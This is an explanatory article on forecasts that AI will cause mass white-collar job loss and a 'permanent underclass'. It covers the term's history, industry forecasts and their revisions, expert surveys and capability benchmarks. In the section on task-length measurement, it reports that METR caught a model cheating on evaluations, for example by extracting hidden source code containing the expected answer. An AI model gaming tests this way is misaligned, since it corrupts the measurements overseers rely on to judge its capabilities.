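# Forecasts of mass job loss and a permanent underclass from AI, and the evidence that would test them

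## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over work that people used to do. Economists have argued about it since the early nineteenth century, mostly with factories and farms in mind. Since 2025, executives of leading AI companies, investors and journalists have forecast that AI will soon remove a large share of white-collar jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. Some people in the industry go further and expect most of the population to lose its economic security permanently, an outcome they call the "permanent underclass". In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, a 2026 essay for The New York Times, Jasmine Sun writes that most people she knows in AI "think the median person is screwed". She adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme version.

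The forecast sounds like one prediction, but it contains five:

1. AI will be able to do most white-collar work.
2. Firms will use it in place of people, so that jobs disappear.
3. The people who lose those jobs will not find comparable work.
4. Income from work will fall for most people.
5. The loss will be permanent.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false. A system might draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer but go unused because clients want a named person to be responsible for the draft. Or the law firm might use it, cut its prices, and win so much new business that it keeps every lawyer it has. Jobs can disappear from one occupation while the people who held them move to another at the same pay. Several hundred thousand people can become poorer while the majority earns what it did before. A fall in most people's earnings can last ten years and then reverse.

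The whole forecast holds only if all five claims are true. If someone thinks each claim is 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, but the arithmetic shows how someone can be confident in the first claim, where the evidence is most vivid, and still doubt the last. Incomes could also fall without this chain of events. Even with no layoffs, pay could fall if workers accepted less to stay cheaper than the software.

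### Jobs, tasks and the measures of loss

A task is one kind of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract or answering a billing query. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Observed exposure counts only the tasks people do use it for. Neither measures job losses. If AI can do or speed up seven of an accountant's ten tasks, the accountant's exposure is 70 per cent whether the firm dismisses them, gives them more clients, or does nothing. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the demand for a kind of labour, because a machine does the work.

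Four measures describe what happens to workers afterwards. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people working or looking for work) that has no job. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of all adults who have a job. The real wage is pay adjusted for prices, so it tracks what a worker can buy. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest, the capital share, goes to owners of assets.

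An invented town shows how far these can diverge. Of its 10,000 adults, 6,000 have jobs, 250 are looking for one, and 3,750 are doing neither. Average pay is $60,000, so workers earn $360 million of the town's $600 million total income. Then 100 office workers, each earning $80,000, lose their jobs to an AI system. For simplicity, prices and the town's total income stay the same, so whatever the workers lose goes to the firms' owners.

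| What the 100 do next | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio | Average real wage of those in work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the layoffs) | 4.0% | 60.0% | $60,000 | 60.0% |
| Find similar work at the same pay | 4.0% | 60.0% | $60,000 | 60.0% |
| Take work at $40,000 | 4.0% | 60.0% | $59,333 | 59.3% |
| Keep searching | 5.6% | 59.0% | $59,661 | 58.7% |
| Stop looking | 4.1% | 59.0% | $59,661 | 58.7% |

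The unemployment rate jumps only if the 100 keep looking for work. If they give up, it barely moves, because people who have stopped looking no longer count as unemployed. The employment-to-population ratio falls by a full point in both cases, so it is the better guide to discouraged workers. But it also falls when a population ages, so economists often restrict it to people between 25 and 54. It does not change when 100 people keep their jobs but lose half their pay.

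Average pay falls further if the 100 take worse jobs than if they earn nothing, because people without a job drop out of the average. If they had earned $40,000 instead of $80,000 and then stopped looking for work, the average among those still working would have risen to $60,339. The average wage can therefore rise despite heavy job losses among the low-paid, and the only sure way to see the loss is to follow the same people over time. This is also the only way to test whether the loss is permanent. A town's unemployment rate is the same whether one group of 100 people spends three years searching for work or a new group of 100 replaces the last every three months as its members find jobs.

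The labour share can fall while workers' pay rises. Suppose the town's income grows over a decade from $600 million to $900 million, and total pay for the same 6,000 workers grows from $360 million to $450 million, with prices still flat. Each worker now earns $75,000, a quarter more than before, but the labour share has dropped from 60 to 50 per cent. Sun writes that most economic research supports the expectation that mass automation would lower the labour share. That may well be right, but it would not establish the fourth claim, that most people's earnings go down.

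### "Underclass" from Myrdal to the welfare debates

The word "underclass" is sixty years older than the AI forecast and was first used in an argument about technology and jobs. Robert Aponte, in *Definitions of the Underclass*, credits its first American use to the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who wrote about poverty in the United States in the early 1960s. Myrdal meant the long-term poor, who had gained little from post-war growth. He attributed their poverty mainly to rising skill requirements, which concentrated unemployment among people who had the least schooling and could least afford more.

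Much of the present argument follows the mechanism Myrdal described in his 1963 book *Challenge to Affluence*, which the economist Brad DeLong (2026) reconstructs in a commentary, *READING*. New machinery cut demand for unskilled and farm labour, and for some crafts that had once been secure, while raising demand for educated workers. Large firms then hired by credentials, tests and interviews, which shifted demand further in the same direction. Educated workers did overtime while the rest faced long joblessness. Earlier generations of displaced workers had been able to sell their basic skills elsewhere, but Myrdal thought this one could not. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books explained in October 1963, he thought the market for untrained labour was shrinking, so those pushed out would "remain permanently outside". The reviewer sympathised with the programme of retraining and redistribution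 but complained that Myrdal asserted the central diagnosis more than he demonstrated it.

The forecast failed in the near term. DeLong notes that the following decade brought some of the strongest growth in modern American history and a sharp fall in unemployment. He does not think this settles the longer-run worry about people who lack the skills a technical economy rewards. Myrdal did not think machines alone produced the problem. In Sweden, where labour was scarce and the state paid for retraining and relocation, the same kind of automation left no large excluded group.

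Other writers of the 1960s kept to the economic sense. Tom Kahn, of the League for Industrial Democracy, applied the word in 1964 to the long-term unemployed, and Michael Harrington warned in 1969 of a "hereditary underclass". But Aponte's search of the decade's literature found very few uses of the word. Sun writes that the term gained currency in the 1960s for factory workers left behind by automation. *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, an article in the conservative policy magazine City Journal, doubts this. On Aponte's evidence, both are partly right. Automation was part of the original idea, but the group included farm labourers, the old and the young as well as factory workers, and the word was still rare.

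The word "underclass" became common only when its meaning changed. In August 1977, weeks after looting during a blackout in New York, Time magazine ran a cover story on "The American Underclass". According to Aponte, all eleven photographs showed Black or Hispanic residents of city ghettos, and the text dwelt on crime, welfare and deviant values. The journalist Ken Auletta followed with a New Yorker series in 1981 and a book in 1982, concluding that most observers thought bad behaviour, along with poverty, set the group apart. Aponte disputes that such a consensus existed. Four months before Auletta's first article, a Los Angeles Times team had interviewed several leading scholars and settled on poverty as the essential criterion. Auletta's definition prevailed, and by 1989 the economist Isabel Sawhill, quoted in City Journal, listed violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy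 and joblessness as the group's hallmarks.

In *The Invention of the "Underclass"* (2022), the sociologist Loïc Wacquant writes that the word "underclass" dominated American debate about race and poverty from roughly 1977 to 1997. In 1988 the Rockefeller Foundation put $6 million into a research programme on the urban underclass. At the first planning meeting, Wacquant and the historian Michael Katz repeatedly asked what the word meant, but the officers in charge offered no working definition. After the welfare reform of 1996, policy-makers turned to other groups, and researchers followed.

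Writers on AI use "underclass" in Myrdal's sense, mostly without knowing it, to mean people shut out by a change in the demand for labour, whatever their conduct. The older moral sense still survives, though, and some arguments mix the two. City Journal answers Sun by warning that a universal basic income paid for by AI would itself create an underclass, because it would support people who do not work and so encourage drug use, crime and the other troubles on Sawhill's list. Sun means people whom nobody will hire, while City Journal means people whom benefits discourage from working, so evidence about one group is of little use in judging claims about the other.

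### From online joke to political slogan

The current use of "permanent underclass" began as a joke on the social network X. According to an article in City Journal, it was a San Francisco inside joke, "You have [blank] months to escape the permanent underclass", in which the blank stood for the speaker's guess at the time left before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could automate almost all work. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, a social media analysis from August 2026, found that people had earlier used the phrase occasionally as shorthand for inequality, without tying it to AI. Technologists took it up during 2025, and it spread beyond them when Kyle Chayka wrote about it in The New Yorker, which had published Auletta's series four decades earlier.

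Chayka described a half-joking, half-serious idea that people with capital would buy computing power to do the work employees once did, while everyone else would be stuck. One post he quoted gave readers two years to create a podcast if they wanted to escape that fate. Its writer, Jayden Clark, who runs an account that satirises the technology industry, summed up the imagined future for Chayka as one in which "nobody's working anymore" and latecomers can no longer move up.

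Sun's essay followed at the end of April 2026. *notes on AI, labor, and China* (Sun, 2026) explains that the essay is based on more than fifty interviews with researchers, economists and policy people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had already used the word in a January essay, warning of "an unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'" that would at first consist of people with lower intellectual ability and would grow as AI overtook more of the population. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren used the phrase to argue for a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centres.

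It is uncertain how many people mean the phrase literally. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the professor Rory Truex, Sun called it "a meme and a hyperbole" in many respects and said that most of Silicon Valley does not sincerely hold the belief. She did find a widespread expectation that AI would by default increase inequality and reduce mobility. She also found workers in their twenties who said they chose their jobs because they needed to escape the underclass.

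### Three meanings in current use

Some writers mean mass unemployment. Nick Lichtenberg's Fortune article *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (2026) sums up the forecasts as the hollowing out of white-collar work, the destruction of entry-level jobs and a permanent underclass of displaced workers. David George (2026) attacks this version on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. He accuses the forecasters of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. The objection bears on the third of the five claims, because displaced workers can find something else to do if human wants keep growing.

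The objection is much weaker against the frozen class that Sun and Chayka describe. In that scenario, AI and robots become good enough to replace human labour of every kind, including any new work that arises as people want more. Wages stop being a way to get ahead, and each family keeps the position its assets gave it when the change was complete. Strictly defined, a permanent underclass here is a large group with neither paid work nor assets, and no way for its members or their children to gain either. Its members need not be destitute, since a generous state might keep them comfortable, but they could not rise by their own efforts. This scenario requires all five claims to hold, the first in a much stronger form that covers physical as well as office work.

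The picture also assumes that today's owners would keep what they have. *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Sun's essay, questions whether the elite would be spared. It argues that their position depends on control of information, distribution and large organisations, and that AI is eroding all three. It compares them with the European aristocracy, whose hold on land and army commissions seemed natural until industrial war. This is an analogy, and AI may entrench the owners of computing power even while it ruins other incumbents, but the objection identifies an assumption that the frozen-class story seldom defends.

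The third meaning concerns well-paid people who feel left behind by much richer peers. In May 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on X that roughly 10,000 people at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire, while others earning under $500,000 could work all their lives and never be able to. Business Insider (2026) covered the reaction, which included a good deal of mockery, though one user suggested the more careful phrase "relative permanent underclass". The pay gaps are real. In *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, the technology writer swyx compares researchers paid $500,000 a year at one Meta laboratory with colleagues paid more than $25 million at another. Sun told The New Yorker, in remarks repeated by Moneywise, that some technology workers cannot find even a normal salary while others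 collect unprecedented ones. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, says that the meme preys on neurotic, comfortable people who fear ending up merely well off.

The third usage can apply even if all five claims are false. A boom can make a few thousand people very rich while everyone else stays in work on rising pay, as earlier booms have done. People nevertheless offer evidence about one meaning as if it settled another. In September 2026 Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the permanent underclass, arguing that every layer of the AI industry has about twenty significant companies and that hiring of radiologists remains strong. IT之家's report of his remarks, *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”，大家不必过度担忧* (2026), defines the underclass as people who fall behind because they neither work at a leading AI laboratory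 nor use the newest tools. The number of companies is a fair reply to that fear, and radiologists' hiring is some evidence against mass unemployment, though from a single occupation. Neither is evidence against the frozen class, which its believers expect when AI can do every job, including all of a radiologist's work.

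## The forecasts and who has made them

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the forecast that most later ones repeat or dispute. He told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Those figures come from the reporters' paraphrase in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His quoted words are less precise. He imagined a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He evidently meant an unemployment rate of 20 per cent, because about 40 per cent of American adults already have no job.

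Axios also described how the forecast numbers would come about. AI companies keep improving their models, the US government neither regulates AI nor warns the public, and most workers take little notice. Then business leaders see the savings and, "almost overnight", stop creating jobs, stop filling vacancies, and finally replace staff with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own. In this scenario, the first people to lose out are job seekers who are not hired, so a count of layoffs would miss them.

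The two numbers are hard to reconcile. Unemployment starts at about 4 per cent, so a rise to 10 per cent would put another 6 per cent of the labour force out of work. For the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to account for that, such jobs would have to make up 12 per cent of the labour force, and nobody who lost one could find other work. To reach 20 per cent, they would have to make up 32 per cent, which is hard to believe. The upper part of the range therefore requires heavy losses among experienced staff too, or a recession in which the first losses lead to others. Axios described cuts throughout technology, finance, law and consulting, with entry-level posts hit hardest, so the unemployment figure presumably covers senior people as well.

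Amodei repeated the forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes him as writing that AI "could displace" half of these jobs in one to five years, and that he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. Counted from January, the five years end eight months later than in his earlier forecast. His bet extends the forecast to the third of the five claims, that displaced people will not find comparable work. His main condition is that exponential progress continues, "which is not certain". If it does, he wrote in a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

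### The alarm of February 2026

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter deadline in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he told the Financial Times that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. The 18 months end in August 2027. But the forecast is about tasks, and it mainly concerns the first of the five claims, about what AI can do.

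Journalists soon turned the Microsoft AI chief's forecast into one about whole occupations. Angelo (2026) reported the interview in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, under a headline about "all white-collar work" being automated in that time. A week later, Fortune (2026) wrote that AI would completely automate white-collar work in a year to 18 months. Amodei's forecast, which covered half of entry-level white-collar jobs, was also broadened. By June, Mousicos (2026) wrote in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* that he had predicted the potential loss of all white-collar jobs.

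The most widely read forecasts of that month came from outside the large laboratories. Matt Shumer, an AI executive, wrote an essay on X comparing the moment to February 2020, when the pandemic was about to reach an unprepared United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had 85 million views. The comparison suggests fast and surprising change, but by itself it includes no number of jobs or date, so it cannot be tested against later statistics.

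On 22 February Citrini Research, which runs a popular finance newsletter, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38 per cent, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and mass displacement of white-collar workers has trapped the economy in a deflationary spiral. In the opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives it no probability, so unemployment of 4 per cent in June 2028 would not prove the writers wrong. Investors still reacted as if it were a forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that within days Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities had issued a rebuttal based on current economic data.

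### The revisions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2025 that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while wealth grew. On 26 May 2026 he told a bank's conference in Sydney that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since launching ChatGPT in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

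Altman's explanation was that people care about dealing with people. He had let an AI answer his messages, then gone back to answering some himself. He cited no employment figures, and his experience with his own messages is weak evidence about a labour market. He did not fully withdraw the warning, saying he had thought job loss was a real risk worth discussing "and it still may" be.

In February, Suleyman predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction that AI Will Displace White Collar* reports that he corrected the headlines in June, telling a podcast, "I said 'tasks'". He was right about the headlines, but he also reduced his original claim. The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* gives his examples as sending an email, talking to a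 colleague and making a PowerPoint, which he called "sub-tasks".

Amodei changed his argument in May and again in June. At an Anthropic event on 5 May he invoked the Jevons paradox, the economist William Stanley Jevons's nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, Amodei said, the rest "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Each worker would then produce ten times as much, so a firm would keep its whole staff only if it sold ten times as much. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, objects that this speed undercuts the comparison, because markets need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain.

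A few weeks later Amodei made the same objection himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied Anthropic's policy proposals. He sees a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He explains in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons effect and comparative advantage, the tendency of people to specialise in whatever machines do relatively least well. This is a claim about permanence, the last of the five, and it has neither a quantity nor a date. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) likewise says that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

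Others at Anthropic have expressed different views. In the week of Altman's Sydney interview, the co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there is "a real possibility" of displacement on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). In July Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* "bloodbath", presents this as sharply at odds with Amodei. But both forecasts can come true if the rise Amodei forecasts begins after July 2027 and is complete before May 2030, because McCrory's covers only the early part of Amodei's range.

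The warning appeared again in November in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026), which opens by saying AI could replace "growing numbers" of entry-level white-collar workers within five years. If Amodei meant five years from November and was not just repeating his earlier forecast, the end date has moved from May 2030 to November 2031.

### What economists and trained forecasters expect

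*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of expert opinion, run with the Forecasting Research Institute from October 2025 to February 2026. Its respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments or on the platform Good Judgment Open. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

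Respondents first estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers, and robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI matched people's cost and reliability. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate scenario 47 per cent and the rapid scenario 14 per cent.

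They then forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6 per cent in early 2025.

| Median forecast of participation | 2030, all things considered | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
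| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

An ageing population explains part of the fall in each forecast. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues subtracted the economists' 2050 forecast under rapid AI progress from their forecast under slow progress, 59.2 per cent. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too.

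These economists are closer to Amodei than their unemployment figures suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives their unemployment forecast for the rapid scenario as 6 per cent, well under his 10 to 20. But the economists also expect people to stop looking for work, with participation at 59.1 per cent. Together, these figures imply that roughly 55.6 per cent of adults would have a job in 2030, down from about 60. With participation unchanged, unemployment of 10 per cent would leave 56.3 per cent in work, and 20 per cent would leave only 50. So if progress is rapid, the typical economist expects about as few people in work as the lower end of Amodei's range implies, though some of the fall is due to ageing. The larger difference is in the odds, since the economists thought such progress by 2030 unlikely.

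They said they were cautious mostly because they expected AI's effects to be delayed. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and many economists expect slow adoption and shortages of chips, energy and data centres to hold AI back too. They were still very uncertain about the rapid scenario, and their combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45 per cent in 2050.

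Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute's team contacted finished the survey, which is one reason to discount it. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, though the team corrected for this by weighting. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions over a few years, which tells us little about their skill at forecasting employment in 2050. The 14 per cent might well be higher today, because the survey closed before the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Amodei's June essay treats that model as proof of AI's strategic importance. Another problem is that respondents were forecasting which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030. A critic found an error in the framing of a similar question in the institute's separate three-year panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*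 describes, and the institute revised its report.

Even so, the AI professionals surveyed, about half of them from industry, gave a median forecast for 2030 almost identical to the economists'. This casts doubt on the claim in Time's June 2025 essay *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* that there is a "near-consensus" among insiders at the top AI companies that most people will soon lose their jobs to AI. The survey included 27 industry employees, whose answers don't show what the leaders of the laboratories expect.

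### Where the camps part

Tawil sorts the debate into three camps according to which of the five claims they reject. The "alarmed", such as Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, believe that AI will replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade and that new jobs will not make up for it. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the early claims for at least the next ten years, arguing that AI fails too unpredictably to work unchecked and that firms reorganise slowly. The "excited", such as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, accept large effects but deny that displaced workers will lack work, because they expect cheaper services and new businesses to create more jobs than AI removes. Andreessen says that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". The economist David Autor shares the excited camp's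 hope, but only as something good policy could bring about.

Some forecasters have changed their views. In April 2026 Tawil counted Altman among the alarmed, and within two months Altman told an audience in Sydney that his fears had been misplaced.

Tawil attributes the disagreement to differing views on how fast AI will improve and spread, and on how many jobs it will create. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will be. Two experts could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about its effect on jobs.

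### The forecasts as checkable sentences

Most of the industry's statements need rewording before any statistic could contradict them. The table gives a plain reading of each and counts deadlines from the date of the statement.

| Forecast | Checkable sentence | What is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | By May 2030 the US has half as many entry-level white-collar jobs as in May 2025, and unemployment has reached 10% | "Could" gives no probability; no official statistic defines "entry-level"; "wipe out" may mean layoffs or posts never filled |
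| Amodei, January 2026 | By January 2031 AI has displaced half of those jobs, and new jobs have not replaced them all | "Displace" may include people who quickly find other work |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | By August 2027 AI does most computer tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers without human help | "Most" by number or by hours; whether firms must be using it |
| Shumer, February 2026 | None | A comparison with February 2020, with no quantity |
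| Citrini, February 2026 | In June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% | A scenario, with no probability |
| Altman, May 2026 | AI does not cause mass unemployment | "Jobs apocalypse" has no threshold and no deadline |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Employment falls because of AI and does not recover | "Decent possibility", "significant" and "enduring"; no date |
| McCrory, July 2026 | In July 2027 US unemployment is no higher than 4.2% on account of AI | "Noticeably"; how to separate AI from other causes |
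| Economists' median, February 2026 | At the start of 2030 US labour force participation is 61.0% | Little; the rate also reflects ageing and immigration |

A forecast that something "could" happen is hard to refute, because it isn't wrong if the thing never happens. Amodei's May 2025 statement is still the most useful of the industry forecasts, because it names a group, two quantities and a date. Suleyman's forecast has an earlier deadline, August 2027, but it is mostly about what AI can do, which employment data cannot settle.

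### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

Warnings of mass job loss can help sell AI, because a system that replaces an analyst is worth more to an employer than one that saves the analyst an hour a day. Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. He summed up his critics' reply as "You're just hyping it up" and asked what would follow if the warnings were right. He also proposed a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from their models, and pointed out that this was against his economic interest. Proposing the tax commits him to little, since Congress would have to pass it. But warnings can also hurt the company that issues them, because they give politicians and the public reasons to restrict it. In his June essay, Amodei rejects the industry view that AI merely needs "better marketing".

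Reassuring forecasts can also serve a company's financial interests. Altman spoke in Sydney about a week after Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for a share sale, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. A company about to seek money from the public has reason to avoid looking like the cause of mass unemployment. But investors may hope that AI will take over a large part of the world's wage bill, so reassurance is not clearly the better sales pitch. Microsoft has put out both messages. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* reports that, around the time Suleyman was assuring workers that their roles would survive, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was suggesting that firms treat AI agents like human employees.

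Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Amodei's change of tone in May. Either new evidence had persuaded him, or talk of a "bloodbath" had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Neither explanation fits well with his return to the warning in June, though the second could if the pressure had eased within weeks.

AI executives have motives to forecast in either direction, so their unsupported assertions deserve little weight, but those motives don't make the assertions false. McCrory's forecast deserves more weight than Altman's, even though Anthropic pays him, because he published the employment data behind it and contradicted the position his chief executive had been taking. The economists in the survey had less to gain from either answer, but their pay did not depend on accuracy. They received $100 an hour, and the prizes went to the best-argued reasons.

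## Will AI be able to do most office work?

The first of the five claims is that AI will be able to do most white-collar work, whether or not firms use it that way. The executives who forecast this argue mainly from how fast models have improved, so the forecast is only as reliable as the measurements of that improvement. Researchers mainly measure how long a task an AI system can finish, whether professionals think its work is as good as an expert's, and whether a paying client would accept it. The results differ widely, even for the same model.

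### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The test has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they could, and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. Each AI agent gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon.

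A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who could predict which tasks fall into each group would get far more out of the model.

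In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the others would take. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

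Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's time horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

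*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with more open-ended and much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

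### Professional tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers much more office work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that add most to American GDP. Experienced people in each occupation based the tasks on their real work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The model gets the instructions and any files it needs. Other experts in the occupation then compare its result with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be as good or better. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a score of about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2, and later models probably do better.

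Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its subjects by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. The criticism is fair if the aim is to track the best models, but GDPval's broad range of subjects is an advantage for a forecast about most office jobs.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. It consists of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, representing over 6,000 hours of professional labour worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Half of them take a professional more than about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, the data company that runs the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the agent's finished project with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent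 succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

The best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 of the 240 projects, by the middle of 2026. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since, so today's rate is probably higher.

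GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 71 per cent of GDPval comparisons but completed 2.5 per cent of the Remote Labor Index projects. Much of the difference must come from the kinds of work tested. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D modelling, architecture, animation or audio, which require specialist programs, while most office workers produce documents and spreadsheets. GDPval's subjects are closer to office work, but the Remote Labor Index better reflects how that work is done, because a worker has to deliver the whole project and the client can reject it.

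Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to correspond to real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession from end to end.

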